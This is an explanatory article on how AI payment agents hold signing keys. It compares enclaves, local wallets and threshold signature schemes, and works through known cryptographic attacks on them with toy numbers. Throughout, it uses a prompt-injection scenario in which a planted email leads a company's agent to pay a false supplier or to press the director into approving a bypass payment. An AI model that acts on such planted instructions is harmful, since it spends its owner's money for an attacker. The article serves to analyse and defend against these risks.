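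According to AWS, an attacker who controls the host cannot extract keys or modify the enclave's code. The attacker can still withhold requests and stop payments. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can request any payment the rules allow. AWS describes this limit more favourably, saying that even a fully compromised agent cannot move funds outside the "policy envelope". If the furniture maker allows payments of up to $5,000 to new addresses, the $4,200 payment to the false timber merchant is inside that envelope.

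### A wallet on the agent's own machine

MoonPay (2026), a crypto payments company, released the Open Wallet Standard on 23 March with contributions from more than 15 organisations, including PayPal and Circle. The open-source software keeps encrypted keys on the user's computer. Ledger Insights' *MoonPay opensources wallet standard for AI agents with help from PayPal, Ethereum* explains that developers had been putting keys in configuration files and program arguments, from which they could end up in logs or in the text that the language model reads. With the standard, the agent instead calls a signing function and gets back only the signature.

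*open-wallet-standard*, the download page for the Python version of Open Wallet Standard, states that keys are "decrypted only inside an isolated signing process", but Ledger Insights reports that the current software decrypts and signs in the same process as the agent's code. The software keeps the key out of swap files and crash dumps and wipes it after signing, which leaves an attacker only a short time to read it from memory. According to the specification, this risk is "not fully mitigated in the current in-process model", and the standard lists key isolation as optional guidance.

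An attacker may not need to read the memory. Open Wallet Standard's *key_ops.rs*, part of the source code, shows how an owner gives an agent access:

1. The owner enters a passphrase, and the software decrypts the wallet's secret.
2. The software generates a random token for the agent.
3. It encrypts a second copy of the secret with a key derived from the token, and stores this copy in a file on the same computer.
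4. When the agent requests a signature, the software checks the rules and then uses the token to decrypt the copy.

The token therefore decrypts the secret as well as granting access. Anyone who gets both the token and the file can decrypt the secret with their own program, without running the rule check. One of the project's tests uses the token to decrypt a stored copy and recovers the twelve-word seed phrase of a test wallet. An agent that has the token and can read files on its computer can therefore leak the key.

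The rules are also stored in local files, so anyone who can write to them can change the rules. In this version of the code, the rule check receives no payee or amount, and the daily total is always zero, although the download page advertises spending limits. Open Wallet Standard's *ows-core 1.4.0* still reserves the daily total for future use or custom tools. An owner who wants a spending limit must supply a separate program that decodes the transaction. Even that program cannot find the payee if the agent submits only a hash, and Docs.rs' *Module key_ops* lists a function that signs a raw hash for an agent.

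Running the signer as a separate process helps only if the agent cannot control that process. WDK, a wallet toolkit, runs its wallet as a background program that accepts connections only from the operating-system user who owns it. This keeps out other users of the computer, but not an agent running under the owner's account. Cubist notes that an attacker on the same machine could read the signer's memory. Operating systems can stop ordinary users from reading the memory of each other's programs, but they cannot stop an administrator. If the whole computer is compromised, the attacker can generally read the key the next time the wallet uses it.

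### A network of nodes

Mysten Labs, the company behind the Sui blockchain, launched Sui Seal MPC in June. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that the service gives shares of the agent's key to independent nodes, none of which can sign alone. Contracts on Sui can set rules such as daily caps and permitted counterparties.

The threshold and the choice of node operators determine how hard it is to read the key. Bitcoinist's article, which is based on another outlet's report, doesn't give the threshold, the operators or the number of nodes. An owner would need these details to judge the claim that the nodes are independent, because five nodes run by two companies may offer no more protection than two nodes. Splitting the key limits an attacker who compromises one host to one share, but it doesn't stop an attacker who compromises the agent from requesting whatever the rules allow.

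Anyone can read the rules if they are in a contract. The owner still has to find out who can change them, since a Sui contract's publisher may keep the right to upgrade it. Whether each node checks requests against the rules itself also matters. In the general design that the Ethereum Foundation describes for institutions, a separate policy engine checks each request and passes it to the nodes. If the nodes sign whatever the engine passes on, an attacker who takes over the engine can get signatures without any key shares.

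The nodes' operators can also freeze the money by refusing to sign. The Ethereum Foundation recommends having a way to withdraw the money without them, such as a transaction signed in advance that moves it to another account. An owner who relies on a single enclave needs this too, because the enclave's operator can switch it off.

### How the agent proves its identity

All these services need a way to recognise the agent. Dziembowski, Jarecki and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Password-Protected Threshold Signatures* (2025), because a user who hands over one key for safekeeping then has to hold another key to use it. In Breez's *Using Turnkey*, a guide for developers who build on Turnkey, for example, the developer's server generally holds no signing key but does hold an API credential whose permissions depend on the policy.

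If a thief copies this credential from the furniture maker's agent, he can send requests from his own computer. This is less serious than the theft of the signing key, because the company can cancel the credential without moving its money, the service can log his requests, and the rules still apply. But if the rules allow any payment up to the full balance, he can take $200,000 before the company cancels the credential.

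Turnkey says that a signature over the complete request proves both possession of a registered credential and "approval of that specific request". That approval comes from whoever holds the agent's API key, so the furniture maker may know nothing about the request. The approval is just as valid when a planted email prompted it.

Some designs give this credential further powers. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) describes an enclave service in which the agent's key also encrypts the account's key for storage in an outside database. The agent can use its own key to request an export of the account's key and decrypt the result on its own computer. The enclave applies its rules to export requests, so the owner can forbid exports. But a thief with both the agent's key and a copy of the database could apparently decrypt the account's key without going through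 the enclave. Turnkey encrypts stored keys with the enclaves' own secret, so an API key and a copy of the database would not be enough to decrypt them.

Developers can also make the credential harder to steal by keeping it in hardware. text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024) discusses this for web browsers. If a login works only with a key in the computer's hardware, a thief who copies the login can't use it on another computer, but malicious software on the original computer still can. The article describes this as a significant improvement for closely monitored office computers, because the thief has to act on the monitored machine. For an agent, the same approach would stop a thief from using the API key elsewhere, but it would not stop planted text from getting the agent to use it.

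### Protecting the shares with a password

Dziembowski and colleagues avoid the second key by using a password that the user remembers. If the user registered the same password with several servers that used ordinary password checks, an attacker who broke into one could try millions of guesses against its records (an offline dictionary attack) and then log in to all the others.

In this scheme, the servers help the user turn a password into a strong key without learning the password. The user converts the password into a group element P, picks a random number *r* and sends *r*P to a server. The server multiplies this by its own secret *k* and returns *kr*P. The user then removes *r* to get *k*P. For example, if the multipliers are numbers modulo 17, with *r* = 3 and *k* = 5, the server receives 3P and returns 15P. The user multiplies this by 6, the inverse of 3, to get 90P, which equals 5P.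 The server sees only a randomly masked value, and the user does not learn *k*.

Suppose the user sets this up with three servers, any two of which are enough. Each server's answer unlocks one share of a random encryption key, and two shares reveal that key. The signing key is also split, so that a signature needs two servers and the user's own share. During setup, the user encrypts her share with the encryption key, leaves the encrypted copy with the servers and erases everything else. To sign, she enters the password, recovers the encryption key with the servers' help, decrypts her share and takes part in an ordinary threshold signature.

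An attacker who breaks into one of the three servers learns nothing about the signing key or the password. If he breaks into all three, he still has to guess the password, but he can try guesses as fast as his computers allow. With fewer than three, he gets one guess for each run of the protocol. If he learns the password but controls no server, he needs two servers to cooperate for every signature, so the servers can limit his requests, demand a second proof of identity or apply the owner's rules.

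The scheme adds little overhead to threshold signing, but the ECDSA version has a proof only for the case where every server must take part. A user with an ordinary Ethereum account would then be unable to sign if any server was down. The version that tolerates missing servers uses BLS, a different signature scheme.

Passwords have the advantage that a person can memorize them, but an unattended agent has to read its password from a file or the computer's memory, where a thief can find it as easily as an API key. WDK's documentation advises anyone who automates its wallet to give the passphrase to only one trusted process and remove it right after use. It also warns against giving an agent access to the options that read secrets from other programs.

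If a program has to store a secret anyway, a long random one is better than a password because nobody can guess it. The scheme would still be useful with such a secret, since a thief who broke into every server could not sign without also stealing the agent's secret. A memorable password makes more sense for a person who approves unusual payments on a separate device. The agent then never learns the password, so planted text cannot trick it into entering the password.

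### Speed against concentrated trust

MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet, chose an enclave over threshold signing for its agent service. It says a signature takes 4 to 5 seconds when five nodes hold the key, even with a modern protocol. Fewer nodes and better servers would reduce the delay, but MetaMask says signing would still be slower than with a single key. It considers the extra delay and complexity unnecessary for a product meant to sign quickly under tight rules. It also wants a policy engine because agents are prone to "hallucinating and behaving unpredictably".

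The Ethereum Foundation's design for threshold custody also includes a policy engine, so the need for one is not a reason to prefer enclaves. The delay is a better reason, although MetaMask gives no breakdown of it and was preparing to sell an enclave service when it published the figure. The two-party protocol of Adjedj and colleagues needed only about 50 milliseconds of computation. Five nodes have more to exchange over the network, but presignatures let them do much of that work in advance. A furniture maker that pays twenty invoices a day would hardly notice a five-second delay, but an agent that pays for each web request would notice it.

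An enclave is faster because one machine holds the whole key while it signs, but this is also the main objection to it. The Ethereum Foundation calls a single enclave a single point of compromise. An enclave's users rely on the manufacturer for isolation and attestation, and on the operator to keep the service running and install security updates. An attacker may learn secrets from side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, or restore an old copy of the enclave's data to reset a spending limit. For Turnkey's service, Amazon designs the isolation, runs the data centres and signs the attestations, so a serious flaw at Amazon could undermine all three.

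Polygon, another blockchain company, responds to this concern by having independent organisations run the policies that control its enclave wallet's access to keys. Polygon says users can then check the arrangement themselves instead of trusting the operator, though the wallet still relies on Amazon's enclaves for isolation.

The Ethereum Foundation would use single enclaves only for trials and for keys used in everyday operations, and would split more valuable keys across several enclaves run by independent parties. Splitting keys brings back the delay that MetaMask wanted to avoid. It also works best with hardware from different manufacturers, since one flaw could otherwise expose every share of a key.

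## What threshold signature proofs assume about the requester

When several machines hold shares of a key, the requester also decides which machines to ask, what to show them and how many requests to run at once. For the furniture maker, the requester is the agent, which may be acting on a planted email and may hold a share itself. Proofs for threshold signatures allow for a hostile requester. *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes* (Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao, 2024) lets the attacker send any request to any honest signer. It assumes an honest coordinator only during key generation, because a dishonest one could announce its own public key as the group's.

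The proofs rule out forgeries, but how much that protects the key's owner depends on what counts as a forgery and whether the software behaves as the proofs assume.

### Five levels of forgery

With one signer, a forgery is a signature on a message that the signer never signed. With several signers, some may have signed the message and others not, so the definition has to set how many must have signed it before a signature no longer counts as a forgery.

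In 2022 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare, Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu based such definitions on the leader request. This is the coordinator's package, which contains the message, the chosen signers and, in schemes like FROST, the values those signers prepared in advance (the commitments Dᵢ and Bᵢ).

Their five levels run from TS-UF-0 to TS-UF-4 (UF stands for unforgeability). The levels differ in which answers honest holders must have given before a full signature on a message stops counting as a forgery. In the table, *t* is the threshold and *c* is the number of holders the attacker controls, so he needs *t* − *c* more contributions. The last column applies each level to a 3-of-5 key when the attacker controls holder 5. The table uses the version of TS-UF-4 that Cremers and colleagues repaired.

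| Level | A signature on message *m* is not a forgery if | 3-of-5 key, holder 5 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| TS-UF-0 | at least one honest holder signed *m* | one answer |
| TS-UF-1 | at least *t* − *c* honest holders signed *m* | two answers, possibly to different requests |
| TS-UF-2 | at least *t* − *c* honest holders answered the same request for *m* | two answers to one request |
| TS-UF-3 | the TS-UF-2 condition holds, and the honest holders who answered are exactly those whose genuine prepared values the request contains | two answers to one request, and no silence from a holder whose genuine values it contains |
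| TS-UF-4 | the TS-UF-3 condition holds, and every honest holder on the request answered | two answers to one request, and no silence from any honest holder on it |

Suppose the agent is holder 5, also acts as coordinator, and wants a signature on the $4,200 payment to the false timber merchant. At level 0, the signature no longer counts as a forgery once holder 1 answers, although holder 1 and the agent have only two of the three shares they need. A scheme could let the agent complete the signature with those two shares and still meet the definition.

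This gap matters little for small groups. Wang and colleagues note that level 0 security implies level 1 security, with a loss of up to the number of ways to choose *t* − 1 holders from *n*. If an attacker could finish the signature after one honest answer, a second attacker could guess which holder would give it, take over that holder from the start and win at level 0. With five holders and a threshold of three, there are ten pairs to guess from, so the level 1 attacker is at most ten times as likely to succeed. With 100 holders and a threshold of 51, there are about 10²⁹ sets, so the guarantee is very weak.

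Level 1 requires two honest holders to sign, but the agent can collect their signatures in separate requests. On Monday it asks holders 1 and 2. Holder 1 signs, and holder 2 refuses because the payee is new. On Tuesday it asks holders 3 and 4 about the same payment, and only holder 3 signs. Two honest holders have now signed the message, so level 1 no longer protects the owner. At level 2, a full signature would still count as a forgery because neither request got two honest signatures. But no level stops the agent from trying all six pairs of honest holders until one agrees.

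Levels 3 and 4 matter when a request lists more holders than it needs. Suppose the agent lists holders 1, 2, 3 and 5. Holder 3 compares payments with the company's orders, and holders 1 and 2 sign partly because holder 3 is on the list. At level 2, their two answers are enough. At level 3, holder 3 must answer too if the request contains the values holder 3 prepared. At level 4, holder 3 must answer even if the agent made up values in its name. An owner who wants holder 3's check to be compulsory must also program the other holders to refuse any request that doesn't list holder 3.

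Bellare and colleagues presented the levels as increasing in strength, but Cremers and colleagues found a scheme that meets the original level 4 and fails level 3. In that scheme, holders check that they are listed in the request but not that the prepared values next to their names are their own. An attacker can insert false values for an honest holder, and the holder still answers. The original level 4 required only that every listed honest holder had answered, so the result did not count as a forgery. It did count as one under level 3, because a holder had answered a request that lacked that holder's genuine values. Cremers and colleagues restored the order by adding the level 3 condition to level 4. Bellare and colleagues replied that they had meant to exclude such schemes but had forgotten to say so.

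Cremers and colleagues also used an automated prover to check whether the holders listed on a request are always the ones who signed. An attacker who controls some holders and the signing traffic can break this property at levels 2 and 3 but not at level 4. Unless the scheme reaches level 4, an owner investigating a false payment can't treat the list as proof of who approved it.

### FROST, FROST2 and FROST2+

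FROST reaches level 3 and FROST2, a faster variant, reaches level 2. Both results also cover strong unforgeability, which ties each signature to a particular request. They assume that a trusted dealer created the shares and that the attacker chose in advance which share holders to compromise. For keys that the holders generate themselves, Wang and colleagues credit both schemes with only level 0, and therefore level 1. An owner who avoids the risk of a dishonest dealer therefore has a weaker proof.

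FROST2 is faster because it uses one binding factor ρ for the whole request, where FROST uses a separate one for each signer. The joint commitment becomes R = ΣDᵢ + ρ·ΣBᵢ, and whoever submits values last can cancel somebody else's. In the 3-of-5 example, the agent lists holders 1, 2, 3 and 5, waits for the others' values and submits

D₅ = −⅓D₁ − ⅔D₂ − D₃

together with the same combination of the B values. The sums now contain two thirds of holder 1's values, one third of holder 2's and nothing of holder 3's. Once holders 1 and 2 have sent their partial signatures *z*₁ and *z*₂, the agent computes

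s = ⅔z₁ + ⅓z₂ + ⅙·e·x₅

This is a valid signature, although holder 3 never answered. The fractions convert the Lagrange weights for four signers into those for three. Holder 1's weight, for example, falls from 15/4 to 5/2. The trick fails against FROST because FROST gives B₃ and B₅ different binding factors, and both factors change unpredictably whenever the agent changes B₅.

Wang and colleagues, who work at the company Solv Protocol, propose a variant called FROST2+, which makes every holder prove that its prepared values are its own. Holder *i* picks another random number *v*, publishes V = *v*G and hashes V with its public values to get a number *a*. It then publishes

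u = v + a·xᵢ + a²·dᵢ + a³·bᵢ

Before signing, the other holders check that *u*G = V + *a*·(xᵢG) + *a*²Dᵢ + *a*³Bᵢ. The agent cannot pass this test with the D₅ above, because it does not know the number *d*₅ for which D₅ = *d*₅G. It also cannot invent values for holder 3, because it does not know x₃.

Wang and colleagues claim strong unforgeability at level 4 for this scheme. Their proof treats hash functions as perfectly random and again assumes that the attacker chose in advance which signers to compromise. It also relies on the one-more discrete logarithm assumption, which says that an attacker who is given *q* random group elements, and can learn the secret number behind any *q* − 1 elements of his choice, still cannot find all *q* secret numbers. The main proof covers keys issued by a dealer, and the paper extends it to keys made with PedPoP. In their benchmarks, FROST2+ performed about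 as well as FROST2 and 64–79% faster than FROST when the signers had already done the preparatory work.

The claim is new, and its proof is loose because it must run a successful forger a very large number of times to break the assumption. The proof therefore gives little guidance on how large the numbers must be in practice. An owner who wants level 4 sooner can use FROST and give each holder an additional ordinary signature key to sign its prepared values. Bellare and colleagues proposed this, and Cremers and colleagues proved that it also reaches the repaired level 4. Each holder must then manage a second key.

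### Many requests at once

A simpler threshold Schnorr scheme would have each holder publish a single commitment, with no binding factor. It works if the requester finishes one signature before starting another. A requester that keeps several sessions open can combine the holders' answers into a signature on a message that no honest holder saw.

The toy key from earlier, 5 modulo 17, shows how. The agent controls the coordinator and holder 2, whose share is 11 with weight −1. Holder 1 has share 8 with weight 2. The agent opens two sessions for small, permitted payments, and holder 1 commits to the nonces 3 and 6 by publishing 3G and 6G. The agent adds these to get 9G, which it will use as the commitment for a large payment to the attacker. Hashing 9G with that payment gives, say, *e* = 4.

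The agent has not yet sent its own commitments for the two small payments. By trying different ones, it can change their hashes as often as it likes, and it stops when the two hashes add up to 4. Suppose it finds 9 and 12, which sum to 21 and leave 4. Holder 1 then answers both sessions:

- For the first payment, it returns 3 + 9 · 2 · 8 = 147, which leaves 11.
- For the second payment, it returns 6 + 12 · 2 · 8 = 198, which also leaves 11.

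The agent adds the answers to get 22, then adds its own part for the large payment, 4 · (−1) · 11 = −44. The total is −22, or 12 modulo 17. Signing with the whole key would give 9 + 4 · 5 = 29, which is also 12 modulo 17. Holder 1 applied its spending rules correctly to two payments, but the agent has a valid signature on a third.

With a realistic modulus and only two sessions, the agent would not find a matching pair, but each additional session gives it more combinations to try. Cryptographers call this problem ROS, and Benhamouda and colleagues found an algorithm that solves it quickly once there are roughly as many open sessions as the modulus has binary digits, about 250 for Ed25519. In *One-More Unforgeability for Multi- and Threshold Signatures*, Navot and Tessaro use that algorithm to attack HBMS, a multisignature scheme that combines the signatures of separate keys. They obtain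 more signatures on a message than the signers issued, and a similar attack works on mBCJ, another scheme.

In FROST, holder 1's effective commitment is D₁ + ρ₁B₁, where ρ₁ is a hash that covers the message and everyone's commitments. Each time the agent changes its own commitment to adjust the hash in one session, ρ₁ changes, and so does holder 1's effective commitment. This changes the sum that the agent was going to use for the large payment, which in turn changes the target of 4.

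Navot and Tessaro formalise the goal as one-more unforgeability, meaning that ℓ runs of the signing protocol on a message yield at most ℓ signatures on it. They show that FROST meets this goal, assuming ideal key generation. ROAST, a version of FROST that copes with unresponsive signers, does not meet it because of an attack they call trivial.

Even under this definition, the number of runs can exceed the number of times any one honest machine has signed. With the 3-of-5 key, a corrupted holder 5 can complete one signature on a message with holders 1 and 2 and another on the same message with holders 3 and 4, so two signatures exist although each honest machine signed only once. This is harmless for an ordinary transfer, since the running number lets the ledger accept only one. But software that identifies a payment by its signature could count it twice, and Navot and Tessaro note that attacks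 based on altered signatures have been costly on blockchains.

### A nonce known before the message

Some ECDSA systems prepare presignatures and reveal the commitment R before the requester chooses a message. Groth and Shoup show that this helps an attacker, especially if the wallet also derives many keys from one.

Additive key derivation turns a signing key *x* into a family of keys *x* + *w*, where *w* is a public number called a tweak. Anyone can compute the matching public key, *xG* + *wG*. The method is part of the Bitcoin standard BIP32. *rwc2022 : Threshold ECDSA with additive key derivation and presignatures* (Rebekah, 2022) describes BIP32 as the de facto standard for deriving keys in cryptocurrency wallets. An owner might use additive derivation to give each supplier or agent a separate address without storing more keys.

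An ECDSA signature made with the derived key is

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·(x + w)) = k⁻¹ · ((h + r·w) + r·x)

The message hash *h* and the tweak *w* affect the result only through the sum *h* + *r*·*w*. The number *r* comes from R, so an attacker who sees the presignature knows *r* before he asks for anything. He can then proceed as follows:

1. He searches for a harmless message with hash *h* and tweak *w*, and a harmful message with hash *h*\* and a different tweak *w*\*, such that *h* + *r*·*w* = *h*\* + *r*·*w*\*.
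2. He asks for a signature on the harmless message under the first derived key, using the presignature he has seen.
3. He presents the same signature with the harmful message and the second derived key.

For example, let the key be 5, *r* = 4 and *k*⁻¹ = 2, with arithmetic modulo 17. The sum *h* + *r* · tweak is 10 both for a message with *h* = 6 and tweak 1 and for a message with *h* = 2 and tweak 2. The two messages therefore get the same signature, since 2 · (6 + 4 · 6) and 2 · (2 + 4 · 7) both equal 60, which is 9 modulo 17.

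The search takes about *q*^(1/3) steps if roughly *q*^(1/3) tweaks are available, where *q* is the modulus. The best known attack on plain ECDSA takes about *q*^(1/2). Rebekah estimates 85 bits of security, compared with ECDSA's usual 128, so the attack takes about 2⁴³ times less work. It still requires a great deal of computation and an enormous choice of derived keys, so a signer that accepts only a short, fixed list of tweaks is much less exposed.

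Presignatures can also be dangerous without key derivation if the signer accepts a bare hash. The attacker picks a number *c* and computes R\* = *c*R, which gives a value *r*\*. He hashes the harmful message to get *h*\* and asks the signer to sign *h* = *h*\*·*r*/*r*\*. From the answer *s* he computes *s*\* = *s*·*r*\*/(*c*·*r*), and the pair (*r*\*, *s*\*) is a valid signature on the harmful message. This takes almost no computation. If the signer insists on the full message and hashes it itself, the attacker has to find a message with the right hash. Groth and Shoup know of no obvious way to do that faster than attacking plain ECDSA.

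Plain ECDSA withstands requests to sign bare hashes, at least in the idealised model that Groth and Shoup use. An interface that accepts bare hashes may therefore be merely inconvenient until a wallet company adds presignatures for speed, which can make it insecure. The owner could not find the harmful message in the log either, because the log would contain only a number that is not the hash of any known payment.

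To prevent this attack, the holders add a public random number δ to the nonce after the request arrives, so *k* becomes *k* + δ and R becomes R + δG. The attacker must then commit to a message before he can know *r*. With this change and no key derivation, Groth and Shoup prove essentially the same security as for plain ECDSA, even if the signer accepts bare hashes. With additive derivation, the security bound worsens in proportion to the number of permitted tweaks, but the cube-root attack no longer works.

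The holders can still finish in one round. Overnight they prepare pieces of a random number *u* and of the products *k*·*u* and *x*·*u*. When the request and δ arrive, each holder adds δ times its piece of *u* to its piece of *k*·*u* to get a piece of (*k* + δ)·*u*. The holders then reveal this product and *h*·*u* + *r*·*x*·*u*, and divide the second by the first to get the signature.

The holders need a source of public randomness that nobody can predict. Rebekah suggests the hash of the previous block on a blockchain, but an attacker can read that hash before sending his request and work out *r* from it. The holders could instead compute δ by hashing the public key, the message and the tweak, which adds no overhead and resembles FROST's binding factor. Groth and Shoup expect this to stop the cube-root attack but have not analysed it formally.

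### Learning the key from failed signatures

A requester that also holds a key share takes part in the calculation and can submit numbers that make it fail. If the failure depends on another holder's secret, each attempt reveals something about that secret. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, used such failures to extract complete keys from commercial wallets. All three work at Fireblocks, which sells a competing product, but they published working code for their most practical attacks.

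The Broken Record attack targets a two-party ECDSA protocol that Yehuda Lindell published in 2017. Party B encrypts its key share and sends it to party A, which can calculate with the encrypted share but not read it. To sign, A uses the encrypted share to produce an encrypted partial signature. B decrypts this, completes the signature and checks that it is valid.

A dishonest party A includes a division by two in the encrypted calculation. The encryption and the signature use different moduli, so they agree on half of a number only if the number is even. For example, if the encryption works modulo 35 and the signature modulo 17, dividing by two means multiplying by 18 in the encryption and by 9 in the signature.

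- If B's share is 8, the encrypted calculation gives 8 · 18 = 144, which leaves 4. The signature formula needs 8 · 9 = 72, which also leaves 4, so the signature is valid.
- If B's share is 11, the encrypted calculation gives 11 · 18 = 198, which leaves 23, or 6 modulo 17. The signature formula needs 11 · 9 = 99, which leaves 14, so the signature fails.

A learns from the outcome whether B's share is even or odd. It then subtracts that digit and repeats the process with four, eight and so on, learning one binary digit per attempt. In a test on their own account at the wallet company ZenGo, Makriyannis and colleagues recovered the company's share after 256 signatures and combined it with their own to get the whole key.

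If the furniture maker's agent held one share and a wallet company the other, an attacker in control of the agent could do this with ordinary invoices. At twenty payments a day, he would need about thirteen days. No rule about payees or amounts would stop him, because each request would be for a payment the furniture maker owed. Afterwards he would have the whole key and would no longer need to send requests.

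Lindell's security proof is still correct. He instructed the parties to stop signing after an invalid signature and mentioned that failures might leak parts of the key. But the software treated a failure as an ordinary error and tried again. Makriyannis and colleagues found no implementation that avoided this mistake.

Following Lindell's instruction would let anyone who could alter a single bit of a message in transit cause one failure and lock the wallet indefinitely. A software bug would also lock it, and the wallet company could not easily tell a bug from an attack. Makriyannis and colleagues therefore recommend that A attach a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the encrypted partial signature correctly. B checks the proof before decrypting, so it can reject a manipulated value without revealing anything about its own share.

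A similar flaw affects ECDSA software based on oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of several values from a sender without the sender learning which one. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* explains that wallets run this slow procedure a few times during setup and reuse the results for many signatures. A check catches most cheating, but whether the check fails depends on some of the other party's secret bits, so a cheating party can learn a few of those bits in each run. One such leak is harmless, but over many runs with the same setup the cheater learns all the bits and, if the threshold is two, can then compute the signing key.

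Trail of Bits recommends excluding the cheating party or discarding the shared setup after a failed check. Of the public software libraries it looked at, only one warned developers not to run the protocol again. Most only reported a message such as "correlation check failed".

Watching for failures does not catch every dishonest co-signer. Another attack by Makriyannis and colleagues needs sixteen signatures, all of which can look normal. Verichains, a security company, reported in 2023 that a single malicious participant could extract keys from several widely used libraries after one or two signatures without causing a failure. Those libraries already used zero-knowledge proofs but had weakened them. One company, Multichain, had cut a proof in its software from 128 rounds to 1, so a dishonest participant could pass half the time by guessing.

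Verichains advises owners of affected wallets to create new keys and move their money after installing the fix, since someone may already have extracted the old key. Refreshing the shares would not help because that leaves the key unchanged.

### One signature, two purposes

A requester can also get a signature honestly and use it somewhere the signers did not intend. The NEAR blockchain has a network of nodes that jointly hold threshold keys, and a contract on the blockchain accepts signing requests. One method, `sign`, signs whatever data the caller supplies. Another, `verify_foreign_transaction`, produces a signed confirmation that a transaction took place on another blockchain, such as Bitcoin. Bridges, which release assets on one blockchain after a deposit on another, rely on these confirmations.

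The contract used to check only that a key had the right mathematical type for the method, so the same key could serve both methods. A caller could write the data for a Bitcoin deposit that had never happened, submit it to `sign` and receive a genuine threshold signature. A bridge that trusted the key would accept the signature as confirmation of the deposit and could release money against it.

NEAR repaired the gap in pull request 2163 of its `near/mpc` repository, which adds a `DomainPurpose` field to each group of keys. The field can be `Sign`, `ForeignTx` or `CKD`, the last of which is for deriving private keys for applications. Each method now rejects keys whose purpose doesn't match its own. The code does not show whether anyone exploited the gap.

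No unforgeability level covers this case, because the nodes signed exactly the data that the caller sent and the bridge verified a correct signature on it. The signature showed only that a caller had asked the nodes to sign the data, but the bridge treated it as proof that the nodes had checked that the event happened. Separate keys prevent this confusion, as does a label in every signed message stating its purpose, provided that every verifier checks it.

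An owner can create the same problem on a smaller scale by using one key for both payments and logins. If the furniture maker's agent logs in to a supplier's website by signing text from the site with its payment key, a dishonest site could send the hash of a payment as that text. A signer that accepts bare hashes cannot distinguish the payment from a login.

### The message the owner wants

Cryptographers no longer have to assume that a requester opens one session at a time, because a binding factor makes answers from different sessions useless when combined. Fresh randomness means they also don't have to assume that the requester chose the message before seeing the nonce. Zero-knowledge proofs let the other holders of key shares check the requester's calculations, and using separate keys for separate purposes prevents a signature requested for a login from authorizing a payment. Each of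 these repairs deals with something a machine can check from the request, the keys and the protocol's numbers.

The formal game that Cremers and colleagues define doesn't test whether the owner wants the payment. A request must list valid signers, but its message can be any string of bits, and an honest signer is one that follows the protocol. Suppose nobody has corrupted any of the five holders, and the agent asks holders 1, 2 and 3 to sign the $4,200 transfer to the false timber merchant. Each finds its own prepared values on the request and answers it. Every honest holder on the list has answered the same genuine request, so the signature satisfies even the repaired level 4. One of the three could have refused under its own rules before signing, but the proof doesn't take those rules into account.

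## Who should hold the key shares

The holder of a threshold key share can refuse a request that passes every cryptographic check, but only if it has a rule to apply and the information to apply it. For payment agents, designers often use a 2-of-3 key and give one share to the agent, one to a policy service that applies the owner's spending rules, and one to the owner.

### What each pair can do

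Suppose the furniture maker adopts this arrangement. The agent's share is on an office computer, an outside company runs the policy service, and the director keeps the third share on her phone.

The agent and the service sign everyday payments together, without the director. When the timber merchant's genuine invoice arrives, the agent prepares the transfer, the service checks it, and each contributes a partial signature. An attacker who misleads the agent, or who steals its share and its login, can get any payment the service's rules allow, but no others. If those rules send every new payee to the director, the agent and the service can't complete the $4,200 transfer to the false merchant on their own.

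The agent's share also limits what the service can do. A dishonest employee who switches off the service's rules still has only one share and needs a partial signature from the agent or the director. This works only if the agent's software signs nothing but payments that the agent itself started. If it joins every signing session the service opens, the employee can get anything signed. The employee could also send the agent a false invoice, and the agent might then start the payment itself.

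The service and the director can sign without the agent, so they can pay urgent bills if the office computer breaks down, or move the money to a new account if someone takes over the agent. But if the director stores a readable backup of her share with the service, the service has two shares and can empty the account.

The agent and the director can sign without the service, so the company can still reach its money if the service shuts down. But signing this way bypasses every rule. Planted text could make the agent tell the director that the service is down and ask her to approve a payment on her phone. One careless approval could cost the company the full $200,000.

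The ledger cannot tell which pair signed, so any difference in what a pair may do has to come from the holders' own software.

*Guardian*, a wallet design for agents, assigns the shares this way and calls the holders the agent, the governor (which enforces the policy) and the sovereign (the human overseer). The three pairs are used for normal operation, manual override and emergency bypass. The bypass pair is presumably the agent and the sovereign, since it is the only one without the governor.

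According to *Guardian*, the governor "releases its share" after the policy check passes. In a threshold protocol, this should mean the governor contributes a partial signature. If the governor sent the agent its actual share, the agent would have two shares and could sign alone from then on.

The designers tested the wallet on Ethereum with a threshold ECDSA protocol. Key generation took one second, with some of the data computed in advance. Signing took a median of 1.1 seconds, and the policy check took less than 2 milliseconds. The signing test ran on a single computer, so it didn't include the network delays of a real deployment. The figures don't measure how often the governor would catch a harmful payment. A check that consults the company's order records would probably take longer than one that only reads the transaction.

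Some 2-of-3 wallets have no separate share for enforcing the policy. Docs.rs' *MPC Agent Wallet SDK* describes a library in which the agent, the user and a recovery guardian hold the shares. The library checks the policy rules inside whichever program calls it, so an attacker who controls the agent's program can skip them. The attacker still needs a partial signature from the user or the guardian, but the rules are enforced only if that other holder checks them too. In the library's example, the program also passes the transaction and the hash to be signed as separate values. Unless something compares the two, the program could submit a harmless transaction for checking and the hash of a harmful one for signing.

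### An agent without a share

The owner can also give the agent no share and let it only submit requests. A thief who breaks into the agent's computer then gets at most a login, which the owner can cancel more easily than a stolen share. Because the agent takes no part in the signing calculation, it cannot submit the manipulated numbers that Makriyannis and colleagues used to extract keys from commercial wallets.

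When the agent holds no key share, the operator of a signing service that holds the whole key, or enough shares to sign, can sign without a request. Giving the agent a share protects the owner mainly against the service. Another holder's checks have to protect the owner against a misled agent, and they work equally well when the agent has no share and only submits requests.

Vultisig's *The Custody Wars Are Over. Everyone Lost* (2026) describes two of the company's products, which differ in who holds the key shares. In the "secure vault", the agent proposes a transaction and two of the owner's devices sign it. In the "fast vault", the agent holds one share and Vultisig's server holds another. The server adds its partial signature as soon as it receives a request with the vault's password, so an agent that has the password can pay without anyone else's approval. Vultisig calls this a deliberate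 trade and recommends the fast vault only for limited, everyday spending.

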